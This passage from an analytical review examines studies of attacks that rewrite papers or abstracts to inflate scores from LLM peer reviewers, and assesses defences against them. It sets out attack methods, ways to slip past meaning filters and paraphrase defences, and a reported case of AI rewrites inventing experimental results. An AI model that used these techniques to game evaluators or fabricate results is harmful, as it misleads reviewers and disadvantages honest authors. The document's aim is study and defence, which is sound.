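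### Praise rises more reliably than criticism falls

In Yang and colleagues' loop, the second LLM judge rated the new reviews as more positive about strengths than the original reviews in 86.1% of rounds. The criticism became milder in 68.4% of rounds and harsher in the other 31.6%. In 18.4% of rounds, the reviews became both more complimentary and more critical.

Yang and colleagues describe AI reviewers as easier to impress than to convince. In 15.8% of the rounds in which the rating rose, the criticism also became harsher, so new praise could apparently outweigh it.

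They also describe the 31.6% as the rate at which attempts to answer criticism backfire, but the figure covers all rounds, whether or not the edits tried to answer a criticism. Two sets of reviews of an unedited paper would also differ a little, and the second set would be harsher about half the time by chance. Without a comparison to repeated reviews of unedited papers, it is unclear how many of the harsher reviews resulted from the edits. The difference between 86.1% and 68.4% is still good evidence that the edits increased praise more reliably than they reduced criticism.

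### How one paper went from 3 to 6

Yang and colleagues follow one paper through the attack. The paper proposes a way to measure how much information survives when software compresses data with many variables into a few dimensions, and reports tests on two datasets with five compression methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first rated the paper 3, a rejection, and listed five strengths and six weaknesses. After the attack, which left the datasets, methods and numbers unchanged, Claude rated it 6 and raised its marks for soundness, presentation and contribution from 2 to 3 each.

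One of the original criticisms was that two datasets were too few for a leading conference. The attacking model added no data but described the two datasets as "complementary data regimes". The new review repeated that phrase among the paper's strengths, as part of what it now called comprehensive validation. A milder form of the criticism remained, as the review still described the experimental scope as narrow.

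Other complaints changed in similar ways:

- The first review noted that the paper didn't compare its measure with others based on information theory. The attacking model added a paragraph explaining why one such comparison was impractical. The second review mentioned the explanation before repeating a softer version of the complaint.
- The first review found the theory insufficiently rigorous. The attacking model restated a known mathematical bound as a formal proposition with a proof, and the second review asked only for deeper analysis.
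- The attacking model also volunteered some minor limitations. Two of them turned up as new weaknesses in the second review, while three of the original six had disappeared.

Yang and colleagues argue that the AI reviewer mistook the appearance of dealing with a problem for a solution. Their argument is convincing for the criticism about datasets, but less so for another criticism that vanished, the lack of a computational complexity analysis, because they report that the attack added one to the discussion. If that analysis was correct, the reviewer was right to drop the complaint.

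This attack was also unusually successful, with a gain more than twice the Sonnet 4.5 average. Scores usually levelled off at 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper had concrete gaps in its experiments, so missing evidence still had some effect. This paper scored higher even though its narrow testing remained a listed weakness.

### Why do the judges respond this way?

The controlled rewrites show that certain edits change scores. They don't show why, and several explanations are possible.

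Clearer writing is the most innocent explanation for the higher scores, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the edited papers scored better because they were clearer and deserved it, the mark for presentation should rise along with the overall rating. In Ming Li and colleagues' data, the two were only weakly related, with rank correlations of at most 0.30. Changes in the mark for contribution followed the overall rating much more closely with most reviewers, with correlations of up to 0.80. In addition, the strict prompt told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment, yet the gap for evidence framing was larger under that prompt (0.72 points) than under the standard one (0.46).

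Ming Li and colleagues suggest instead that AI reviewers treat confidence and emphasis as signs of scientific merit. Strong papers often do sound more confident, so a model could have learned the association from the papers in its training data. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tests where the association comes from.

Evidence from other kinds of text is mixed. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measures how well attributes of an answer predict which of two answers an LLM judge will prefer. Judges preferred the more assertive answer 64.9% of the time, but they also preferred the more hedged answer 54.3% of the time and the one with more qualifications 64.6% of the time. These are only associations, and answers with careful qualifications may simply be better, but the results suggest that LLM judges don't always penalize caution.

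Another possibility is that judges take a text's description of itself at face value, as Sonnet 4.5 seemed to do with the "complementary" datasets. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested something close to this with short answers to exam-style questions. They left each answer unchanged and added a statement that it had been carefully revised and professionally refined. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the statement raised the average score by about 0.8 points out of 10. Adding a few scholarly terms raised it by less than 0.2.

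Judges may also fail to notice when a caveat is missing. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven LLM judges choose between a sound answer and one with a planted flaw. On 245 difficult items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly 89.7% of the time overall, but only 59.2% of the time when the flaw was an omitted qualification, where guessing would give 50%. If AI reviewers of papers also tend to miss omitted caveats, an author can delete a necessary one at little risk, while adding one draws attention to a weakness.

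Xu and colleagues went furthest in testing causes, because they intervened inside the judge. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded how these changed when an answer carried a misleading cue, such as a note that most reviewers had found it unhelpful. This gave them a direction v, and they could then shift the activations h of one layer along it:

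h′ = h + α × v

α sets the size of the shift. Adding the direction while the model judged an answer without the cue lowered the score, as though the cue were present. Subtracting it while the model judged an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result.

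The experiment shows that changing this internal signal is enough to produce or remove the bias. Xu and colleagues point out that the cue may also affect the score in other ways. They tested three fairly small open models with short answers and blunt cues. Explaining the penalty for hedging in the same way would require finding a direction for cautious wording in a model that reviews whole papers, then checking that removing it closes the score gap between the cautious and confident versions.

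## Does the rewritten text still mean the same, and is the higher score a mistake?

AI reviewers tend to score confident wording above cautious wording, so a search for high scores will tend to favour rewrites that strengthen a claim. An abstract that claims more than the original is no longer a paraphrase, and its higher score may be due to the new claim. PAA relies on two automatic filters to prevent such changes in meaning.

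### What the filters can miss

BERTScore compares two texts token by token. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The method matches every token in the rewrite with the most similar token in the original and averages the similarities, which gives the precision P. Matching in the other direction gives the recall R. The final score combines them:

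BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose an abstract contains the sentence "These results suggest that our method may reduce errors on small datasets", and the rewrite changes it to "These results show that our method reduces errors on datasets". The new sentence is more certain and covers datasets of any size, even though eight of its ten words also appear in the original.

Suppose those eight words each match at 0.97, "reduces" matches "reduce" at 0.95, and "show" matches "suggest" at 0.85. The deleted words "may" and "small" have no close counterpart, so their best matches reach only 0.60. With these invented numbers, P is 0.96, R is 0.90 and BERTScore is about 0.93, well above Kaneko's threshold of 0.85. The change would matter even less in a whole abstract, because replacing one word out of 200 can lower the average by only about 0.005.

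Kaneko doesn't say whether the 0.85 threshold applies to raw or rescaled BERTScore values, which determines how strict it is. With BERTScore's default model for English, even unrelated sentences score around 0.83, so some researchers rescale the results to put such pairs near zero. A threshold of 0.85 would be demanding on the rescaled values, but on the raw ones it would exclude little more than abstracts about something else. Kaneko acknowledges that BERTScore may not fully capture whether two academic claims are equivalent.

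The perplexity filter removes garbled text but doesn't detect changes in meaning. A paraphrase that changes "our method may reduce errors" to "our method reduces errors" can pass the filter because both sentences are equally natural.

Together, the filters make it likely that the winning abstract is about the same work and reads about as smoothly as the original, but they can't guarantee that it makes the same claims. Because PAA picks the highest-scoring draft that passes the filters, a passing draft with a strengthened claim has a good chance of winning if the judge rewards the change.

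### Did human readers think the meaning survived?

Kaneko had three PhD students, two in language processing and one in machine learning, compare 64 randomly chosen abstracts with their rewrites. They scored a rewrite 2 if every claim and detail was the same, 1 if some had changed but the core message had not, and 0 if the meaning was substantially different. They also rated how natural each rewrite was as academic prose, from 0 to 2.

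For comparison, the annotators also rated plain paraphrases and rewrites by PAIR, a jailbreaking method that has no rule about preserving meaning. The table gives each annotator's average.

| Method | Same meaning | Natural prose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 1.8, 1.7, 1.5 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.8 |
| PAA | 1.7, 1.7, 1.8 | 1.7, 1.8, 1.6 |
| PAIR | 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.4, 1.6, 1.4 |

PAA and plain paraphrasing didn't differ significantly on either measure, while PAIR did far worse on meaning. PAIR's low marks show that the annotators noticed large changes.

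PAA's marks aren't perfect, though. If an annotator's average is 1.7 and no abstract got a 0, then 30% of the abstracts got a 1, which means the annotator found a claim or detail that had been changed, dropped or added. Plain paraphrases got about as many 1s, so PAA seems to be about as faithful as ordinary paraphrasing by a language model.

Kaneko doesn't report whether the abstracts that lost marks for meaning were also those whose AI reviewer scores rose most. If they were, changed claims could explain part of the rise. The annotators compared the abstracts with each other, not with the paper, so they could have given the same penalty to an exaggeration and to a new detail that the paper supports.

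### What did ICLR's reviewers think of these papers?

ICLR publishes its reviews, so Kaneko could compare the AI ratings with human reviewers' ratings of submissions to the 2025 conference. A positive number means the AI reviewer gave the higher rating.

| Version read by the AI reviewer | AI rating minus human rating |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.4 |
| Plain paraphrase | +0.1 |
| PAA with Qwen 3 | +0.9 |
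| PAA with GPT-4o | +1.3 |
| PAA with OLMo 3 | +1.3 |
| PAA with Gemini 2.5 | +1.6 |
| PAA with Sonnet 4 | +1.9 |

Kaneko concludes that PAA produces inflated scores that don't match human judgement, but the human reviewers had read the papers with their original abstracts. The comparison shows how far the AI rating moved from human judgement of the original text. No one knows how those reviewers would have rated the rewritten version.

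The starting gap of −0.4 also comes partly from the study's design. Kaneko selected manuscripts that the AI reviewers had scored low, which by itself tends to put the AI ratings below the human ones. The scales also differ, since Kaneko's has no 5. By this measure, plain paraphrasing made the AI reviewer more accurate, which is a good reason to give little weight to small differences.

The larger score increases are harder to dismiss. It seems unlikely that experts would add almost two points for a reworded abstract, but that is an intuition that Kaneko's data don't test.

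### Merit instead of meaning

Lin Li and colleagues replace the requirement that the meaning stay the same with a requirement that the experts' verdict on the paper change by no more than a tolerance ε. They chose this standard because human experts will go on reading papers alongside AI reviewers, so an attacker has to avoid rewrites that lower the experts' opinion. But the formula also excludes abstracts that raise the experts' opinion by more than ε, which an attacker would welcome.

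This standard is better than Kaneko's for judging whether the higher score is a mistake. Two abstracts can have the same meaning but differ in clarity, so a higher score for a perfect paraphrase isn't necessarily wrong. If the expert verdict stays the same while the AI score rises, at least one of the AI scores is wrong.

Lin Li and colleagues report no test of the standard with human reviewers. They changed only the abstract and assumed that merit stayed the same. Their conclusion that the AI reviewer rewards stylistic features unrelated to merit follows only if that assumption is true.

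The tolerance may also be generous. They describe ε as the noise inherent in human peer review, and Baumann and colleagues found that two human ratings of the same ICLR 2026 paper correlated at only 0.18. If ε is as large as the usual disagreement between two reviewers, a rewrite could raise the experts' verdict by a full point and still count as leaving merit unchanged.

The prompts for the three rewriting strategies differ in how well they protect against this:

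- The meaning-preserving prompt forbids changes even to emphasis and technical precision. Gains from this strategy are the best evidence of error, provided that the attacking model obeyed, and only the model itself checked that.
- The Rewriting prompt asks for better "clarity, coherence, precision, motivation, and overall persuasiveness". It tells the model to frame the problem clearly, state concrete contributions and avoid hype. A good human editor might work from the same list.
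- The Overclaiming prompt asks for more clarity too, along with a stronger framing of the contributions.

Two of the three strategies are meant to improve the abstract. Rewriting succeeded most often, and its score gains are also the easiest to defend as deserved.

### The case that the new score is right

Reviewers are supposed to assess how clearly a paper is written. ICLR's review form has a mark for presentation, and the journal rubric that Lin Li and colleagues used covers whether the abstract is clear and accessible. They also list communication among the qualities peer review should judge. Yang and colleagues accept that reviewers may give credit for clearer writing.

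Clarity can properly affect the other marks too. A reviewer who can't work out what a paper claims can't tell whether the experiments support it, and may reject good work as a result. If a better abstract fixes that, the marks for soundness and contribution should go up even though no experiment has changed, because the original low score was the mistake. Some of those low scores may also have been bad luck, which would fit the finding by Ming Li and colleagues that low scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones to fall.

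One result from Lin Li and colleagues fits this account. They measured how closely the eight ratings of a paper agreed, on a scale from 1 (all different) to 4 (all identical). Agreement increased after successful attacks with the Rewriting and meaning-preserving strategies. In their example of an unstable judgement that became stable, it rose from about 2.7 to 3.5. They regard this as an added danger, because an editor is more likely to trust a stable verdict. But we would also expect more agreement if the new abstract were harder to misread.

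This is weak support because the comparison includes only successful attacks. An attack counted as successful only if the new ratings were significantly higher than the old ones, and new ratings pass that test more easily when they are close to one another.

### Soundness rose more than presentation

The AI reviewer marks soundness, contribution and presentation alongside its overall rating. Lin Li and colleagues found that the marks for soundness and contribution rose more than the mark for presentation after successful attacks. They conclude that the higher ratings come mainly from inflated judgements of the science.

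This answers the simplest version of the objection well, that the judge gives a little extra credit for nicer prose, because that credit should appear mostly under presentation. It is less convincing against the idea that a clearer abstract corrects a misunderstanding. ICLR's form defines soundness partly as whether the evidence adequately supports the central claims, so an abstract that states those claims more carefully could deserve a higher soundness score.

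The choice of papers may also have produced some of the pattern. Lin Li and colleagues calculated these changes only for papers whose overall rating had risen significantly. In Ming Li and colleagues' experiment, most reviewers' overall ratings followed the contribution mark much more closely than the presentation mark. Papers selected for a higher rating would then tend to show a larger rise in contribution than in presentation, whatever raised the rating.

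Lin Li and colleagues' most persuasive evidence is the paper whose score rose from 3 to 6 after a meaning-preserving rewrite. Gemini 3 Flash also listed fewer weaknesses and gave it higher marks for soundness and contribution. If the rewrite changed no claims, the same evidence supported the same claims, so the higher soundness mark could be right only if the judge had misread the original, even though it was given the rest of the paper.

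### Fluency did not improve

Lin Li and colleagues also measured the abstracts' fluency, using their perplexity under GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. Abstracts from the Rewriting strategy were slightly less fluent than the originals, and the other two strategies made no obvious difference. The researchers argue that fluency should have increased if better presentation had raised the scores.

The measurement can't support much weight. They convert perplexity to a four-point scale in two steps, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary:

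p = 1 − log(perplexity) / log V

fluency = (1 − p) × 3 + 1

Perfectly predictable text has a perplexity of 1, so p is 1 and its fluency is 1, the bottom of the scale. The printed formula therefore gives more fluent text a lower score. This may be only a typing error, but if the calculation used the same formula, the abstracts described as less fluent were actually more fluent.

The scale is also so compressed that "no obvious change" could hide a considerable difference. GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an increase in perplexity from 20 to 30 would move the fluency score by only 0.11 points.

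Even if perplexity were measured precisely, it would be a poor guide to clarity. A sentence that names a specific method and result is more informative than a vague one full of stock phrases, but it is also harder to predict. The Rewriting prompt calls for that kind of detail, so a clearer abstract could well have a higher perplexity.

In Kaneko's human check, annotators found plain paraphrases and PAA abstracts about equally natural, but the PAA abstracts' scores from AI reviewers rose far more. Ordinary polish can't explain that difference, although luck in the search probably explains some of it. However, the annotators rated grammar, word choice and style, not how easily a reader could find the paper's contribution.

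Kaneko also found little relation between the rise in a paper's score and how much more positive the written review became. A reviewer who had come to appreciate the paper would presumably say so in the review, so the higher score looks more like an error than a change of mind. But Kaneko measured positivity with an automatic sentiment classifier, and such tools may miss the difference between mild and serious technical criticism.

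### Some rewrites contained invented results

Baumann and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen papers that had gained at least a point from paper laundering, their single automated rewrite of the whole paper. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some were not:

- One paper had acquired a section on an experiment that nobody had run, complete with invented accuracy figures.
- Another had a new theorem without a proof.
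- A third had a section of generic answers to reviewers' questions.
- One had a new section on societal impact, which Baumann and colleagues thought was reasonable, since the paper was about making undetectable deepfakes.

A paper with made-up results deserves a lower score, so a higher one is a mistake. Five papers are too few to estimate how common this is, and all five came from the successful rewrites. The inspection also doesn't show that the invented material caused the gains, since papers whose scores fell may have contained just as much of it.

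The finding also applies more to laundering than to paraphrase search, because laundering prompts the model to add missing content, while a search that rewrites only the abstract can't add a section to the paper.

Baumann and colleagues also found that, in an average laundered paper, the model added 52 hedging words and removed 29, and added 34 words of emphasis and removed 23. They take these changes as a sign of gaming rather than improvement. We can't tell from the counts alone, because the prompt also asked for properly limited claims, and an honest editor following that instruction would add hedges too.

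Baumann and colleagues address the objection that laundering simply makes papers better. They reply that nobody checks the rewrites, that authors remain responsible for any plagiarism or false claims in them, and that papers end up sounding alike. These are good reasons to discourage the practice, but they don't show that any particular score is wrong.

Yang and colleagues' case study contains a clearer example of error. Before the attack, the AI reviewer wrote that the paper "addresses a genuine gap". After the attacking model strengthened the list of contributions, the reviewer called the work the first to address a "fundamental gap". Whether a paper is the first of its kind depends on the earlier literature, which rewriting the paper doesn't change. The reviewer seems to have repeated the paper's own description.

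In the same review, the reviewer also went from complaining that the paper gave no clear guidance to praising its clear practical utility. That change is fair if the longer discussion did contain usable guidance.

### The missing test

Human experts could directly test whether the higher scores are mistakes by reviewing both versions. Each reviewer would get either the original or the rewritten paper, chosen at random, without knowing that the experiment involved rewriting. If the AI rating rose by 1.2 points and the human rating by 0.3, 0.9 points of the AI reviewer's increase would be excess. Equal rises would suggest that the rewriting had either improved the paper or fooled both the human and AI reviewers. To tell which, some reviewers would have to check each abstract's claims against the paper's evidence.

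Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which humans review the original and edited versions of many papers, but they did not run one. They say they can't tell whether their cosmetic edits gamed the judge or improved the papers. Many of the edits clarified or corrected sentences, and others reorganised whole passages, which could help a human reader considerably.

They also describe such reviews as virtually impossible to obtain once the edits have been made. That seems too pessimistic. The original reviewers can't forget the first version, but new reviewers could read either one. The bigger obstacle is the noise in human ratings. Suppose that two experts review each paper, one per version, and that a single rating has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% level, the study would need about

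n = (2.8 × 1.5 × √2 / δ)²

papers. For a difference of one point, that is about 35 papers and 70 reviews, which one research group could manage. For 0.3 points it is almost 400 papers and 800 reviews, which would probably take the cooperation of a conference.

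## Can the manipulation be detected or prevented?

The easiest defence is for a conference not to reveal which model reviews its papers. An author then has to run the search against a substitute model and hope that the wording it finds also scores well with the real judge.

### How much does it help to hide the judge?

In Kaneko's experiments, hiding the judge would have removed about half of the gain. Optimised abstracts gained about 1.6 points with the judge used in the search and 0.8 with other judges. This difference probably overstates the benefit of secrecy, because some of the gain with the original judge may have been luck.

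Lin Li and colleagues took abstracts optimised against GPT 5.4 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash and had other models score them, including the larger GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tried two new review prompts, one with no guidance and one with more elaborate guidance than the original. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the average gain among the successful ones stayed about the same. That average is less informative than it seems, because in any setting a rewrite needs a large rise in score to pass their significance test and count as a success.

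Abstracts gained more when Gemini 3 Flash gave the final score than when GPT 5.4 Mini did, whichever of the two they had been optimised against.

Yang and colleagues found the same thing with adversarial repackaging, their rewrite of a whole paper's presentation. They had each of their three judges score papers optimised against each of the others:

| Judge used in the search | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini |
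|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

Rewritten papers gained an average of 1.42 points when scored by the judge used in the search and 0.88 when scored by a different one. When the search and the scoring used different Claude models, the gain averaged 1.50 points, compared with 0.57 when one used a Claude model and the other used GPT-5-mini. Papers optimised against Sonnet 4.5 gained more from Sonnet 4 than from Sonnet 4.5, so an author can benefit more from a judge that is easy to sway than from correctly guessing which judge the conference uses.

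These numbers may come from very few papers. Yang and colleagues don't give the size of this subset, but all nine gains are multiples of one-fifteenth, as five papers with three reviews each would produce. The general pattern agrees with the other two studies, but a single cell such as the 0.13 could easily be chance.

Keeping the review form secret would help even less, because the gains carried over to other forms. When Sonnet 4.5 scored papers optimised for ICLR's form, the gain was 13% of the scoring range under that form, 12% under NeurIPS's and 11% under ICML's. Conferences publish these forms anyway, because human reviewers and authors need them.

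Each of these searches targeted a single judge and made no attempt to raise scores from others. An author could score every draft with several models and keep the draft with the highest average. Lin Li and colleagues expect this to make the attack transfer better to other judges, as similar techniques do for other attacks on AI models, and regard their own results as roughly a lower bound on transfer. At their prices, the extra reviews would cost a few dollars.

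Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check AI reviewing tools for bias, so Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the prompts and model versions of any they use. A conference could publish these details after making its decisions, but next year's authors would then know what to optimise for unless the conference changed the model.

### Does a judge favour its own writing?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by the same model. This advantage depends on which model wrote the drafts, while the advantage from transfer depends on which judge scored them during the search. An author who knows which model the conference uses as its judge can use that model both to write the drafts and to score them.

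Kaneko compared attacks that used the same model as attacker and AI reviewer with attacks that used different models. The score gain was clearly larger with matching models for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, and slightly larger for Gemini 2.5. Kaneko attributes this to self-preference. Alternatively, a model may be better at predicting what a copy of itself will score highly.

Other studies are harder to interpret. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model that judged the drafts also wrote them, so changing the final judge removed both advantages at once. Baumann and colleagues found that GPT reviewers usually raised the scores of laundered papers more than Claude did. A GPT model had written all the rewrites, so self-preference could explain the difference, but the GPT reviewers may also have been easier to sway. The study had no rewrites by Claude to help separate these explanations.

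The scores from Ming Li and colleagues allow a better comparison, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each rewrote the same papers and GPT-5.5 was also one of the five reviewers. When the rewrites strengthened all six aspects of presentation, all five reviewers, including GPT-5.5, gave higher average scores to Opus 4.8's versions. GPT-5.5 favoured them by the smallest margin, 0.10 points under the standard prompt and 0.23 under the strict one, while the other reviewers' margins ranged from 0.18 to 0.71. If Opus 4.8 is the better rewriter, GPT-5.5's smaller margin could reflect a mild preference for its own rewrites, though one model is weak evidence. The scores also suggest that an author would gain more from choosing a strong rewriting model than from using the same model as the conference's judge.

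### Warning signs in the review

A conference could look for traces of the attack in the reviews its LLM judge writes. Kaneko compared the reviews of the original and optimised abstracts, leaving out the scores, and suggested two signals.

One possible sign of manipulation is that the judge's review becomes slightly less predictable. As the score gain increased, the new review's perplexity rose relative to the old one's, and its content differed more. Kaneko attributes this to the reworded abstract changing which tokens the judge picks while writing the review, which then affects the score.

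A conference couldn't use this signal as Kaneko measured it, because it has only the submitted version of a paper and so no earlier review for comparison. It would have to judge whether a review's perplexity is high in absolute terms, but perplexity also depends on the subject and on the model that wrote the review. That variation could easily hide a slight trend.

The signal may not be specific to manipulation either. AI reviewers rely on stock phrases. For example, Baumann and colleagues found the question "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers. A review with fewer stock complaints might be more favourable and less predictable even when the author improved the paper honestly.

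Kaneko's other signal is a high score with a lukewarm review. PAA uses only the score, and Kaneko found little relation between a paper's gain in score and how much more positive its review became. A conference could therefore flag papers whose scores are higher than the written comments seem to justify.

This check probably wouldn't catch other versions of the attack. Yang and colleagues' loop rejects any new version of a paper unless the written reviews also improve, so the comments tend to become more favorable as the score rises. In the example that Lin Li and colleagues show in detail, the attack used only the ratings, but the new review still had warmer praise and fewer criticisms. An author who knew about the check could also add the review's tone to the score that guides the search.

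Kaneko describes both signals as possibilities but doesn't build a detector from them or report a false-positive rate. That rate matters because most authors are honest. ICLR 2026 had 19,490 papers under review. If 2% of them were manipulated, a detector that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag about 310 manipulated papers and 955 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged papers would be honest.

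### Warning signs in the paper

The optimised text shows few signs of manipulation. PAA discards drafts with unusually high perplexity, and Lin Li and colleagues think their abstracts would be hard to distinguish from abstracts that had been through ordinary scientific editing. A detector of AI-written text wouldn't help much, since many honest authors use language models to edit their papers.

Yang and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector would have no clear target. Whether a new paragraph on related work explains a paper's novelty fairly or exaggerates it depends on the science as well as the wording.

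Their argument applies to style, but someone could still check whether a paper's claims match its evidence. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of original and attacked papers without knowing which was which, and rated how well five kinds of content had survived, from 0 to 2. The experimental set-up scored 1.93, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97. Ten of the 30 pairs fell short of the team's threshold for preserved meaning.

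Yang and colleagues conclude that the core scientific content survived and that the low marks reflect narrative framing. But these results suggest that the attack often changed a paper's main claims, which are part of what reviewers assess. A reviewer might notice some of those changes by comparing the paper's conclusions with its results. The reviewer would probably have to be human, because LLM judges often fail to notice when a claim lacks a necessary qualification.

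### Rewording the paper before the judge reads it

If an attack depends on exact wording, a conference can try to break it by paraphrasing the paper before review. Kaneko tested this by paraphrasing the optimised abstract again and, separately, by paraphrasing one to ten randomly chosen paragraphs outside it, since a conference wouldn't normally know which passage an author had optimised.

Paraphrasing the abstract removed part of the gain. Paraphrasing other paragraphs had a weaker effect, which grew with the number of paragraphs.

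A second paraphrase replaces most of the exact phrases that the search selected, so the part of the gain that survived probably comes from something that paraphrasing preserves, such as the order of the points or a stronger claim. For example, if the search changed "may reduce errors" to "reduces errors" in an abstract, a faithful paraphrase will keep the stronger version.

The part that disappeared is harder to interpret. If Kaneko compared the paraphrased version's score with the score from the search, some of the drop could be because luck had raised the search score. The missing control is a new set of reviews of the unchanged optimised abstract. However, Kaneko describes a gradual decline as more random paragraphs changed. If luck were a large part of the starting score, new reviews should have shown a sudden drop after even one paragraph changed.

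It is also unclear why rewording text that the author never optimised should weaken the attack. Kaneko suggests that the optimised words work only in a specific context. Automatic paraphrasing could instead make papers slightly worse, which would also lower the scores of papers that were never manipulated. Kaneko didn't report how random paraphrasing affects those papers.

Paraphrasing submissions before AI review would sometimes harm honest authors, because Kaneko's annotators found that even plain paraphrases sometimes lost or changed a detail. An AI reviewer might then criticise an author for a claim that the conference's software had introduced. Human reviewers could still read the original, but the AI score would be for a text that the author hadn't written or approved.

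An author who expects this defence can include it in the search by paraphrasing each draft several times and ranking drafts by the average score of their paraphrases. This would favour changes that still raise the score after rewording, which are more likely to be changes of emphasis or content. Kaneko tested the defence only against authors who hadn't prepared for it.

### Telling the judge to ignore presentation

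A stricter review prompt is even easier to try. Ming Li and colleagues, for example, used one in their experiment to ask for concrete evidence and discourage credit for presentation alone.

With the strict prompt, the reviewers' average score for the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, and about 95% of papers scored lower. The drop ranged from 0.69 points with GPT-5.5 to 2.23 with Qwen 3.5 Flash. But the papers stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two prompts.

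Sensitivity to wording didn't fall. This table shows how much higher the stronger version of a paper scored than the weaker version for the three features that mattered most, averaged over reviewers and rewriting models:

| Feature | Gap under the standard prompt | Gap under the strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty stance | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope framing | 0.42 | 0.43 |

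Ming Li and colleagues conclude that a stricter prompt has no consistent effect on sensitivity, because some reviewers became more sensitive and others less. But on these three features, the average gap grew or stayed the same under the strict prompt. In one striking case, GPT-5 mini raised a paper's score by 0.47 points under the standard prompt and 0.83 under the strict one after Opus 4.8 strengthened every aspect of the paper's presentation.

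This may be because the prompt asked for concrete evidence, and a rewrite that emphasises comparisons and results makes a paper appear to have more of it. The instruction not to reward presentation helps only if the judge can detect when its assessment of the science is based on presentation.

Lower scores don't solve the problem either. A conference that accepts a fixed share of papers will lower its threshold when all the scores fall, and an optimised paper will still move ahead of unoptimised ones.

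Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tried different review prompts in preliminary experiments on confident and cautious writing, and the effects kept the same direction and statistical significance. Their result and the strict-prompt experiment suggest that better instructions alone won't fix the problem, though neither team searched systematically for a prompt that would.

### Fewer queries and no scores

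A conference can limit how often authors query its own reviewing system, but not how often they query a commercial model. A limit would also have to be very low to stop every attack. PAA requests about two thousand reviews, whereas adversarial repackaging needs at most 27 and paper laundering needs just one.

Companies that sell access to these models might notice an account that requests hundreds of reviews of almost the same paper, but they couldn't see searches that authors run on their own computers with open-weight models. None of the groups that tested these attacks tested query limits or this kind of monitoring.

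Another option is to withhold the score, and AAAI's AI reviews already contain no ratings. But an author can recover much of the missing information from the written review. Yang and colleagues' loop uses a second LLM judge to compare reviews. They tested this judge on pairs of human reviews that rated the same ICLR paper at least three points apart. Without seeing the ratings, the judge picked the review that gave the lower rating as more severe in its criticism for 93% to 96% of pairs and as weaker in its praise for 85% to 91%.

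A single round of an attack usually changes a review by less than that, so comparisons during a search would be less reliable. The author can also get around this by asking a stand-in model for a numerical score. Withholding scores might therefore protect the decision more than it hinders the search, since human reviewers can't be swayed by a score they don't see.

### Would several judges be harder to fool?

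A conference could average the scores of several models, so that an author who optimises against one of them gains less overall. Yang and colleagues' transfer results give a rough idea of the benefit. If their three judges had formed a panel and an author had optimised against one of them, the average gain would have been 1.06 points instead of 1.42, or about a quarter less. An author could recover some of the lost gain by searching against several models.

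The judges on an AI panel tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the panel. Baumann and colleagues point out that human reviewers also have biases, but these differ from person to person and partly cancel out when a conference combines their opinions. A trick that works on one human reviewer may therefore fail on the next, whereas a single style of rewriting raises scores across AI models. The AI reviews were also more alike in content. Two reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 for AI reviewers and 0.81 for humans, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

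Ming Li and colleagues' results are a little more encouraging. Their five judges agreed more about which papers were best than about which papers benefited from rewriting. Averaging their scores would therefore often shrink an unusually large gain from one judge. It can't remove gains that come from preferences the judges share, such as their penalty for cautious claims.

A judge can also resist manipulation simply because it gives most papers similar scores. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added text to papers to try to influence AI reviewing systems. One system, AgentReview, hardly changed its scores, but its scores generally fall between 4 and 6 whatever the paper. A judge that gave every paper a 5 would be impossible to manipulate but useless, so a test of robustness should also measure accuracy.

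In the same experiment, the added text had only a mild effect on another system, possibly because the part that combined the reviews never received that text. This design is less promising against paraphrase. A summary may leave out an instruction such as "give a high score", but a judge that treats a paper's inflated description of itself as accurate will repeat that description in the review.

### Scoring the science separately

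Yang and colleagues propose that an AI reviewer should first score the science from the methods, experiments and results, and only then assess the writing. Better presentation could still earn credit, but it would no longer raise the soundness score. They did not test the idea.

Having the judge score the science without seeing the abstract would work against PAA. It would be weaker against adversarial repackaging, which can also rephrase the technical sections. In the paper whose score rose from 3 to 6, the attacking model put the phrase "complementary data regimes" in the experiments section, so a judge restricted to that section would still have read it.

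A conference could go further and reduce the paper to a plain list of datasets, comparisons and numbers before scoring it. That would remove most of the persuasive wording, but also the explanation of why the experiments support the conclusion. The list would also give little indication of whether the work is new, which depends on how it relates to earlier research.

Both Yang's and Baumann's teams want conferences to test any AI reviewer before they use it. Yang and colleagues recommend changing only a paper's presentation and measuring how far the score moves. This test could help a conference choose between judges, though it doesn't make a judge more robust. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, repackaging raised scores much more with Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5-mini.

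Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They warn that a fixed test can make AI reviewers look more reliable than they will be once authors can query them and adjust. They also found little direct evidence about what authors do after a conference introduces a new defence.

### Leaving the decision to people

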